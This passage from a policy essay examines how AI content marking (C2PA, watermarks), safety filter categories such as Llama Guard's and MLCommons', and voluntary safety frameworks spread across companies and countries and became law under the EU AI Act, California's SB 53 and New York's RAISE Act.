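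Adoption mostly came after the pledge. Leica released a camera that signs its photographs in October 2023. OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to DALL-E 3 images in February 2024, and in May TikTok began reading such records to label uploads. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, all among the first signatories, joined C2PA's steering committee during 2024. By March 2026, LinkedIn, TikTok and Sony were signing content and Google's Pixel 10 phone had Content Credentials built in, according to *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post (Wondrasek, 2026). The post adds that widespread signing had not yet produced a working system for verifying who had signed.

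Watermarking has remained more specific to individual companies, although this may be changing. Massin wrote in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (July 2026) that Google had been partnering with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI to promote trust across platforms.

The order of events fits a modest version of the first premise. The pledge called for companies to work together on a common framework, and four of them joined the existing one within about a year. But it did not create either technique. In the same months, the EU was finishing its AI Act, which included a marking requirement, and the companies knew they would soon have to comply. Leica and Sony had not signed any pledge. The pledge may have brought some of these decisions forward, but companies would probably have adopted similar marks without it.

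### Where the law chooses a technique

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to ensure their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable" as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

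The article does not specify a technique. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) confirms that a provider may use one technique or several, as long as together they meet the four requirements, and that nobody has to keep a full history of each file. The code of practice calls for signatories to use two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, on the premise that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content. Free-form text needs only the watermark, because plain text can't carry metadata. Some output that cannot leave a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, also needs only one layer.

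Even the code names no format or product, but its wording leaves little choice about the metadata. IPTC (2026) concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of the metadata as signed, time-stamped and tamper-evident. IPTC has a stake in this conclusion, since its own list of publishers relies on C2PA certificates, but the description closely matches the steps above. The choice of watermark is much more open, and SynthID is one of several candidates.

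Companies can avoid the two layers by signing the code and proving that another technique works at least as well, or by not signing and convincing national authorities, case by case, that their own measures are adequate. The European Commission has accepted the code itself as an adequate way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026), including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta also signed, though it had refused the earlier code for general-purpose AI. An early version of the list did not include xAI, Midjourney, Apple, Amazon or Adobe, which helped to found C2PA.

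California leaves the technique open in a different way. Its hidden mark must be durable and consistent with widely accepted industry standards. The duties for platforms and cameras refer to "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", without naming the specifications or the body. The law therefore follows the market. If companies moved to a better format, the duty would eventually move with them, but platforms have no duty to read the new format until it is already widely adopted. (The costs of such a move are a matter for the discussion of lock-in.)

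Some details of the 2023 pledge have survived into these rules, while others have changed.

| | White House pledge, 2023 | EU rules and code, 2026 | California act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Audio and images, including video | Audio, images, video and longer text | Audio, images and video |
| Technique | Provenance or watermarking | Signed metadata and a watermark, for most content | Any durable hidden mark that fits industry standards |
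| Name of the AI system in the mark | Yes | Encouraged | Yes, with the version |
| Identity of the user | Not needed | Providers should not process it for marking | Detectors report data that can't be linked to a user |
| Public detector | Promised | Required, normally free | Required, free |

Like the pledge, neither the EU nor California requires a mark to show who made a picture. This is the clearest continuity between the pledge and the laws, but it doesn't show that the pledge locked in the choice, because European data-protection law would have favored it anyway. Lawmakers departed from the pledge on other points without apparent difficulty. The EU extended marking to text, which the companies had left out, and the code calls for using measures together that the pledge had offered as alternatives.

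California's rules may still change. SB 1000 would remove the visible-label option and extend the act to AI companies with fewer than one million monthly users. The state Senate passed the bill by 33 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). It was still pending when the act's first duties took effect in August 2026.

### Whether marks reach viewers

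A viewer learns something from a mark only if the generator adds it, the platform keeps it, and software reads it and displays the result. Tests in 2025 found that each of these steps often failed.

Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. The largest companies' generators were more likely to mark their images, so the share of all AI images with a mark may have been higher. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30%. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in a description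 they had to open. One video is a small test, but the platforms had little excuse for missing it because they could have read its Content Credentials.

All three tests predate the legal duties of 2026, which should have raised the share of generators that add marks. Those duties may have had less effect on whether platforms display the marks. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve them. California's ban on knowingly stripping them starts on 1 January 2027 and covers platforms with more than two million monthly users. At least until then, a social network could go on deleting the records that AI companies must now attach without breaching the marking rules of either the EU or California.

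European law does require some visible notices. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, distinguishes *marking*, which embeds a signal for software to find, from *labelling*, which tells a person directly that AI made something. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish (realistic fakes of existing people, places or events), as well as certain AI-written text on matters of public interest. This duty does not cover personal, non-professional use of AI. If someone makes a fake video of a politician and posts it for fun, the generator has to mark the file, but the poster has no duty under the act to tell anyone.

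Most viewers would therefore have to look for the mark, and the guidelines accept this. The act requires that people be informed no later than when they are first exposed to the content. For a marked file, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when a person who wants to verify the file's origin opens a detector. Under this interpretation, someone who scrolls past unlabelled AI pictures has not yet been exposed to them. This is convenient for companies and hard to reconcile with the stated aim of helping people tell artificial content from authentic content.

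Even a suspicious viewer may not know which detector to use. IPTC notes that fact-checkers have had to upload a picture to each AI company's system in turn. Signatories of the European code have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either with a common system that sends each query to the right detector or with a readable label in the file that points to it.

A missing mark is also weak evidence that a picture is real when many AI pictures lack one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a batch of 200 pictures are AI-generated and that 40% of those reach the viewer with a readable mark. The unmarked pictures are then the other 60 AI-generated ones and all 100 real ones, so an unmarked picture has a 60 in 160 chance of being AI-generated. That is 37.5%, not much lower than the 50% chance before checking for a mark. If 95% of AI pictures kept their marks, the chance would fall to 5 in 105,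 or just under 5%. Viewers therefore get most of the benefit only when nearly all generators and platforms take part.

There is a case for keeping marks out of sight. When Meta signed the code, it warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", PPC Land reported. Fewer labels would also mean less work for Meta, but the concern is reasonable. If every photograph retouched with AI carried a label, people would learn to ignore labels. Hidden marks let a newsroom or an election authority investigate the few files that matter without putting a label on the rest.

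It seems best to treat the hidden mark and the visible notice as two defaults controlled by different parties. AI companies decide whether to mark the files their systems produce, and increasingly they do. Platforms control whether people see a notice, and in the 2025 tests they usually showed none. The hidden mark is a default for software, and it could become hard to change even if the public never notices it, because the difficulty depends on how many programs read the format. It does little to protect ordinary viewers until a platform displays it. California's 2027 rules will require large platforms to look for marks in widely adopted formats, tell users clearly when reliable provenance data is available, and let them inspect it.

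## How a company's settings spread worldwide

When a social network builds the provenance notice that California will require in 2027, it must decide whether to show the notice to users in Kenya and Brazil too. Officials in those countries need not take part in the decision. The second premise, that changes made to satisfy officials in one place become defaults elsewhere, depends on many such decisions and on what other firms copy.

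### One product for every market

The simplest route is for a company to ship the same product everywhere. Regional versions need their own tests and documentation, and staff who know which rules apply where. Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological weapons spread this way. The company attached them to particular models, so a student using one of those models in Jakarta gets the same filter as a student in San Francisco.

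Mueller and Yoo agree that one system is cheaper than several, but point out that AI needs global uniformity less than the internet does. Two computers can't exchange data without a common protocol, but a chatbot in Japan works even if one in France follows different rules. Companies keep their AI products uniform mostly to save money, and they can vary them when a local market is worth the expense.

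The "Brussels effect" is a version of this route in which a strict regulator sets the rules for everyone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term, argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that it needs five conditions. The regulator must govern a large market, be able to enforce its rules, and choose strict ones. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Making a separate product for that market must also be impractical or expensive.

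For AI, the last condition is the difficult one, and whether it is met depends on the rule. A company trains a large model once, at great expense, so a rule about training data or testing before release will probably affect the model that everyone gets. A label or a filter on answers, however, is easy to switch on in one country and leave off in another. Writing before the EU had finished the AI Act, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread, especially through large American technology companies with systems that the EU classes as high-risk. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with standards experts, still found it unclear whether companies would follow European AI standards outside Europe.

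A company can also respond to a strict regulator by keeping its product out of that market. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, grants no rights to people living in the EU or to companies with their main office there, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*. People who only use a product containing the models are exempt. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable. European rules changed where Meta offered the models, but there is no sign that they changed the models themselves.

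### Copies made by other firms

Many firms build on a model they don't own, sending requests to the owner's servers through a programming interface. They inherit whatever the owner has built in. Roberts and Ziosi note that a model's bias recurs in every system built on it, and the same is true of deliberate settings. For example, Meta's Llama Guard is a small language model that reads users' messages and a chatbot's answers and flags the dangerous ones. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes this filter as part of the Llama Moderations API, an interface for screening text and images. When Meta updates a filter on its own servers, every app that calls it gets the new version. This lets the owner spread or reverse a setting quickly.

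Once someone downloads a model, its maker can't update or recall that copy. Other developers also build on downloaded models. For example, NVIDIA (2025) made a multilingual safety filter by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Developers can copy a list of categories as easily as a model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small filter that runs without specialised chips. Its developers took their categories from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that writes AI benchmarks, because results based on their own list would be hard to compare with anyone else's. They merged twelve categories into seven, added material of their own, and left out elections because that part of the list was still unstable. Choosing a shared list to make results comparable is sensible, and it also explains how a de facto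 standard grows, since each new user makes the list more useful to the next.

Standards bodies offer a slower route. MLCommons has a formal liaison with the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies. MLCommons reports that two standards cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, and that it is contributing to another, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a benchmark useful. MLCommons (2026) has also announced an assurance programme based on its safety benchmark, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

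Citing a benchmark as an example doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few companies adopt international AI standards and that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write. They also described unequal participation in the joint committee. Its 45 participating countries have one vote each, but members from the Global South often abstain, and some large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once. One interviewee said that some people are paid to work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

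### Who decided what counts as a hazard

A safety filter needs a list of things to flag, and the most widely copied list spread by several of these routes. Meta wrote its own list for the first version of its filter. *Llama Guard* (2023) explains that the company made a "sample taxonomy" because "there is no one standard".

Four months later, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) listed 13 hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content. Meta released Llama Guard 2 the same month with 11 of them. Llama Guard 3, released in July 2024, covered all 13, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites Vidgen and colleagues as the source.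 The released filter has a fourteenth category, for attempts to misuse tools that run code.

Meta matched the lists on purpose. It complained that developers could not fairly compare filters trained on different policies, and wrote in *Llama Guard 3 8B* that it hoped using the MLCommons list would "drive adoption of industry standards". Meta probably influenced the MLCommons list too. Eight Meta employees co-wrote the MLCommons draft, and two of them, Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, had also worked on the first Llama Guard paper. This is not improper, since people who build filters know which categories are workable, but it means Meta helped write the list and then distributed it with its own models.

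A few of the authors wrote most of the list over ten weeks. They took comments at weekly meetings, interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing lists. Eight of the nine outside organisations they thank by name are British. The benchmark assumed an adult chatting in English in Western Europe or North America. Vidgen and colleagues tried to make the categories broadly applicable by relying on international norms, such as model criminal codes for countries emerging from conflict, but they warned that the list might not suit other languages and that this needed testing.

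*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presented the full benchmark. A working group open to anyone, but made up mostly of researchers and engineers, chose the hazards by consensus. Contributors included people at Makerere University in Uganda and at the European Commission's AI Office. The first version had test questions only in English and treated all places alike. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues call the standard "a baseline for all models in all regions", except for sexual content and specialised advice, which developers may switch off where they don't matter. In about a year, the list of hazards had gone from a draft for Western users to a proposed minimum for the world, before anyone had done much of the testing that Vidgen and colleagues asked for.

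No government pledge called for this list, so it is evidence about how settings spread but not about whether pledges change products. But the list covers some of the dangers that companies promised the White House they would test for, such as help with biological and chemical weapons.

### What a developer receives

A developer who installs Llama Guard 3 gets the filter and a template. For each message, the software fills in the template with the conversation and the list of categories, and the filter returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with a code such as S3, for sex-related crimes. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a software package that sends the 14 categories with every call. Meta includes the filter by default in its reference implementations of Llama 3.1, the sample systems it offers developers as a starting point.

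Hardly anyone would object to flagging help with nerve gas, but countries differ on what other categories should cover. Llama Guard 3 lists prostitution as a sex-related crime, although prostitution is legal in Germany and New Zealand. If a health charity for sex workers in Auckland installed the filter unchanged, the filter might flag some of the charity's chatbot advice as encouraging a crime. It also flags specialised medical advice, so it could flag a Kenyan clinic's chatbot for giving the dose of a malaria drug.

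MLCommons has since revised some of these choices, but Meta kept the old ones in its filter. Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, after AILuminate. NVIDIA, which hosts that version for developers, lists the same 13 categories plus the one for code, and they still include prostitution.

| | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prostitution | Named as a sex-related crime | Not named |
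| Medical, legal and financial advice | Flagged | Acceptable with a disclaimer |
| Information on how to vote | Flagged if false | Unacceptable without a disclaimer, even if true |

In the last row, Llama Guard's and AILuminate's policies can give opposite results, though both are described as based on the same list. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election and tells users to check it, the answer violates Llama Guard's policy but passes AILuminate's rule on advice. A correct date with no disclaimer passes Llama Guard's policy but violates AILuminate's rule.

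Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that developers can rewrite the category descriptions in the template without retraining the filter. They also decide what happens when the filter flags a message, and may choose only to log it. The category list is therefore a default in the strict sense, since developers can change it. Rewriting a description takes minutes, but checking whether the altered filter still works requires test conversations in the right language, which a small firm is unlikely to have.

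### How well the filter works outside English

Llama Guard 3 officially supports English and seven other languages: French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In Meta's internal tests, it missed about 7% of the harmful answers in English and 20% of those in the other languages. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a filter misses harmful content or raises false alarms, was 0.94 in French and 0.83 in Thai.

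Meta's tests of Llama Guard 4, published in 2025, show a larger gap. The filter caught 69% of harmful answers in English but an average of 43% in the seven other languages. The older Llama Guard 3 caught 65% and 45% on the same tests, so the new version improved in English but got slightly worse in the other languages.

Some of this gap may come from where Meta set the threshold for flagging. Llama Guard 4 flagged both harmful and harmless answers less often outside English. It wrongly flagged 11% of harmless answers in English but only 3% in the other languages. A developer could lower the threshold to catch more harmful answers, though this would also cause more false alarms. Developers who install the filter unchanged keep Meta's threshold.

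A developer in Bangkok may still have had no better option than this filter at the time. When Meta gave GPT-4 the same list of categories, GPT-4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3 in every language tested, with 0.69 in Thai. The danger is that the developer reads the English results and assumes they apply to Thai.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, also follows the MLCommons list of categories to stay compatible with other work, although Arabic is not one of the eight languages the filter supports.

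MLCommons has tried to adapt its tests to other places. It described its approach as "global by design" when it released the French version, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). For Hindi, it commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, because its main suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 test questions on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. This improves the questions within each category but does not change which categories are tested. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports results for 109 models and lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese, but not in Hindi.

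### The European code on hate speech

Social media companies provide the closest precedent. In May 2016, after terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on a voluntary code of conduct for illegal hate speech. They promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours. The code carried no penalties, but European politicians had been threatening legislation.

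The code had effects outside Europe because companies checked posts against their own house rules first, and against national law only where necessary. A company that removes a post for breaking German law can hide it in Germany alone, but a post that breaks the house rules generally disappears everywhere.

Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar, argued in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018) that European pressure had in this way changed the rules of speech worldwide. She expected vague terms such as "hate speech" to expand to cover journalism and political dissent. She also worried that one company's mistake could spread to the others through a database that the four companies announced in December 2016. A company that removed an extremist video could add the video's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, and the others could then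 use it to find copies on their own services.

The companies replied that a match would not trigger automatic removal and that each company would apply its own definition of terrorist content. The European Commission defended the code by saying that it covered only speech already illegal in Europe. The Commission's regular published monitoring results showed that companies removed 28% of the reported content in 2016, 72% in early 2019 and about 64% in 2022. Rates below 100% suggest that companies did not simply remove whatever was reported, but they don't show that companies removed the right posts.

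Later reviews led to changes in both the database and the code. The database had concentrated on groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which skewed it towards Islamist material. In 2021 the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which the companies had founded to run such projects, widened the criteria to include attackers' manifestos, among other things. This addressed the complaint about bias but also broadened the database, as Citron had feared. The Commission and the companies revised the code in January 2025. Neither change gave users outside Europe a formal say in the house rules that apply to them.

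This is fairly good evidence that a voluntary promise to one regulator can change a product for everyone. It is weaker evidence that the promise was the main cause, because American officials and advertisers were also pressing the companies to remove extremist content. The parallel with AI filters is closest when users can't change the filter, just as Facebook users can't change its content rules. It is weaker for Llama Guard, because developers who download it can edit its categories.

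### Where the spread stops

Some settings can't be uniform because national laws conflict. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) warns that the EU's standards for the AI Act could fragment markets if they differ slightly from international ones. The Chamber represents businesses that would save money under common rules, but its warning implies that they are far from assured.

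In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of AI commitments arranged by a Chinese industry alliance. Many of these, including red-teaming and dedicated safety teams, would be familiar to the Seoul signatories. Chinese law adds duties absent from the MLCommons list, such as those on content that might undermine the state. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in keeping with those rules.

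These refusals can spread by the same routes as Meta's categories. The best models that anyone can download are now mostly Chinese, and companies in the United States use them too. A start-up in Nairobi that builds on one may inherit choices made to satisfy officials in Beijing, unless it retrains the model. The popularity of Chinese models therefore limits the spread of American defaults, but it also supports the point that defaults cross borders.

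Jedlička argues that full global standardisation is unlikely because regulators will keep diverging. The United States relies largely on voluntary measures, while the EU and China have binding rules of very different kinds, and each approach grew out of institutions that are hard to change. This is a good argument against a single worldwide set of defaults, but the second premise doesn't require one. A setting can reach users in a hundred countries without reaching China, and regulators who disagree about political speech may still accept the same filter for content about nerve gas.

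The MLCommons list is not a de facto standard even among Western developers. *SalamahBench* reports that several leading laboratories use it as a reference, but that many organisations still write their own definitions. For now, a developer who dislikes the list can install a filter that uses a different list.

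## How voluntary practice becomes law

A developer loses that choice once a law requires a practice. No legislature has made the MLCommons categories compulsory, but California, New York and the European Union have based rules on another voluntary practice, the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and two years later California passed a law requiring the largest developers to have one.

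### Soft law and hard law

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal used three properties to distinguish hard from soft law in agreements between states. *Obligation* is whether a rule is legally binding, *precision* is how exactly it describes what states must do, and *delegation* is whether courts or other third parties have authority to interpret and apply it. Hard law is strong on all three, and soft law is weak on at least one. Abbott and Snidal didn't see soft law as a failed attempt at hard law, because when nobody yet knows which rules will work, states can agree on soft ones sooner and adjust them as they learn.

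The scheme also fits company pledges. The White House commitment on marking images was fairly precise about what a mark should contain, but it created no legal obligation and assigned no court to interpret it. A practice can also harden in one respect and stay soft in another, which is roughly what happened to safety frameworks.

There are at least five ways for a voluntary practice to acquire legal force:

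- A legislature can copy it into a statute.
- A law can accept it as proof that a company has met a broader duty. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a company complies if it puts the information in a "system card", a kind of report that developers were already publishing.
- A law can refer to a technical standard, as California's rules on marking content do, so that whoever maintains the standard fills in the details.
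- A customer can write it into a contract. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's guide, predicted that SB 53's disclosures would pass into vendors' documents and advised employers to ask vendors whether they comply. This was a forecast, and there is little evidence yet of how often it happens.
- A court can use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

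How a voluntary practice becomes binding affects how easily it can be reversed. A customer can drop a contract term at the next renewal, but only a legislature can repeal a statute. When a law relies on a technical standard, the standards body can change what the law requires without a vote in the legislature.

### From one company's policy to three laws

Anthropic hoped from the start that frameworks like its own would become voluntary industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws", according to its account of the policy's aims. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* described at the time how Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 released theirs around the Paris summit of February 2025.

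Many other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The Seoul commitments set a deadline for these frameworks.

Williams and Freund also describe these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic makes a similar claim, though it has an interest in taking the credit. The best evidence is the text of SB 53 itself, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In its opening findings, the California legislature states that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The legislators therefore knew they were making an existing practice compulsory, and they gave its uneven adoption as their reason.

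Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then convened a group of experts. SB 53 was meant to implement the group's final report, published in June 2025. A committee analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047, with a "light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

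Legislators narrowed the bill further to meet opponents' concerns. According to another California Assembly analysis, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Anthropic praised SB 53, OpenAI and Meta acknowledged its good points without endorsing it, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to it. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

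New York's original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace most of it with text based on California's SB 53. The new text did not include the ban.

### What the laws require

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon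 of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by an AI acting alone, or a model that escapes control.

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also calls for a framework.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
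| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | The same group | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Framework | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and send to the EU's AI Office |
| Thresholds and safeguards | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses most of them and must justify its choices |
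| Duty to stop if the risk is too high | Only if the company's framework contains one | Only if the company's framework contains one | Yes, by criteria the company sets |

In Abbott and Snidal's terms, SB 53 is strong on obligation and delegation but weak on precision. The state can sue a company for not following its own framework, but the company largely decides what the framework contains. The European code is somewhat more precise. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Unlike either American law, it also includes a version of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

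The three laws have turned the voluntary practice of writing a plan and keeping to it into a legal requirement, but none of them makes any particular safeguard a worldwide default. For example, a company can comply with SB 53 without building classifiers like Anthropic's, as long as its framework doesn't promise them.

This can put cautious companies at a disadvantage. One company might promise to add a filter as soon as a model gives novices noticeable help with biological weapons, while another promises one only when a model could guide a novice through every step. If each then releases a model that falls between those two thresholds with no filter, only the more cautious company has broken SB 53, and it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, or to keep them vague, as many were before any law applied to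 them.

Anthropic has separated its legal duties from its voluntary promises. It addresses the new laws partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, and it keeps its original framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary policy. If the Frontier Compliance Framework is the document SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow, the company can rewrite the voluntary policy without changing its legal duties, and breaking a promise that appears only in that policy would not in itself breach the duty to follow a framework. However, the law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so it still partly covers the voluntary policy.

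Law also shapes voluntary policy. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 introduced regular Risk Reports. Williams and Freund note that the contents of these reports broadly match both the summaries that SB 53 requires companies to send to the state and the model reports that the European code calls for. After a few rounds of this, it will be hard to tell which practices companies chose and which they adopted because of the law.

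### A number that outlived its order

Where the White House commitments had referred vaguely to the "industry frontier", President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a number. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. (Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold.)

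President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was already in SB 1047, and it is now in both state laws. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that also comes from the order.

This number's survival shows that a technical choice can outlast the rule that introduced it. Legislators probably kept the number because it was familiar and because they would have had to justify a new one. No company had volunteered it, so its survival isn't evidence that pledges become permanent.

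The EU chose a number ten times smaller. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. A common rule of thumb shows which models fall between the two thresholds. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) and each token of training text:

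operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The model's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but well below the Californian one.

SB 53 also counts any later training toward its compute threshold. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

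A fixed computation threshold can stop covering models of a given ability as training methods improve. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have needed only about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later, because 36 months contain 4.5 halvings and 2^4.5 ≈ 23. The computation needed would have dropped below the lower European threshold after about 27 months. A model as capable as those the 2023 order was meant to cover could therefore now fall below both thresholds.

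Growing training budgets have the opposite effect, pushing more models over the order's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the most powerful model when the order was being drafted, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a similar flagship two years later would take 3.2 × 10²⁶. The threshold, which covered no known model in 2023, would then cover every leading developer's flagship but miss models with the abilities that worried officials if they were trained with less compute.

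Newsom raised a similar problem when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same computation threshold. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, so a badly placed threshold does less harm, which makes the two decisions easier to reconcile. The threshold is also practical because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody can yet be sure what the model will be able to do.

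### Whether practice should come first

Wildeford argues that moving from voluntary practice to law is a normal way to make safety rules. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices and technical standards through industry associations, and these later became the basis for aviation regulations. Good rules are difficult to write for a poorly understood technology, and a voluntary trial can show whether a practice is workable before the law imposes it on everyone. If too few companies follow the practice, legislators can require it. California gave a similar reason for doing so.

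This argument assumes that someone learns from the trial before the law is passed. For capability thresholds, the most important results came afterwards. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires each framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds. Five months later, Anthropic, which invented the thresholds, reported that its own had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The law had already made them compulsory. The damage is limited, since SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds and companies can revise them. But Williams and Freund warn that the industry should not settle too early on one approach, and a legal duty to have thresholds pushes it towards doing so.

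Wildeford also doubts that AI developers will have as much time as aviation had. Airlines developed their standards over decades, and investigators learned from each crash. He gives the example of a 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania that killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. If a single AI failure could be far larger than that, it is a poor plan to wait for one before finding out which voluntary practices are inadequate.

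The sequence also gives companies a large part in writing their own future rules. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments without any systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Stelling and colleagues gave existing frameworks low scores, so a law that requires companies to follow those frameworks may require fairly little.

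The same objection has come up over child safety. In March 2026 a coalition including EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, urged OpenAI to withdraw a California ballot initiative on AI and children. The coalition argued that the initiative would set a dangerous precedent by letting the companies responsible for the harms write the rules that govern them.

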